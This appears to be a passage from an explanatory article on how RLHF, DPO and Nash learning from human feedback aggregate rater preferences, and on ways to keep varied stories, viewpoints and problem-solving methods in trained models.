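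Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in direct comparisons. RLHF and DPO can do about twice as badly when raters are very reliable, and far worse once the penalty for moving away from the reference model applies. These results are a good reason to reconsider how developers combine preferences, but Nash learning doesn't guarantee more variety. In the two-group example, if raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, C narrowly beats both A and B, so without a penalty Nash learning would give C every time.

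These limits apply when a developer learns only from comparisons. Asking raters how much they care would provide some of the missing information, although people may exaggerate. Giving different groups different answers also avoids part of the problem, because the model no longer has to find one mix for everybody. Brodkey and colleagues show that this does not help in the worst case if the available information about users is unrelated to their preferences.

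### Matching the remedy to the loss

Hiring more varied raters is an indirect way to stop a chatbot from telling the same story repeatedly. More directly, the developer can reward good stories that the model rarely writes, or use a heavier or different penalty in training. Users can also ask for several stories at once. Rewarding rarity also works against typicality bias.

Varied raters are more useful when the model leaves out what some people believe or want. The raters have to judge candidate answers that differ, and the training method must not average their judgments into one compromise. For a contested public question, an answer that sets out several views seems best, since the model doesn't have to guess which group the user belongs to. For matters of taste, such as length or tone, letting each user choose makes more sense.

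The most promising ways to restore lost problem-solving methods involve choosing which problems and solutions to train on, using problems where a program can check the result. A developer could train the model on problems it has just failed, or keep correct solutions that use a rare method. Where no program can check the work, the raters' expertise matters more than their demographic variety. Someone who has only learned geometry with coordinates may mark down a classical proof that they can't follow, so the pool of raters should include people who know each method well enough to tell when it has worked.
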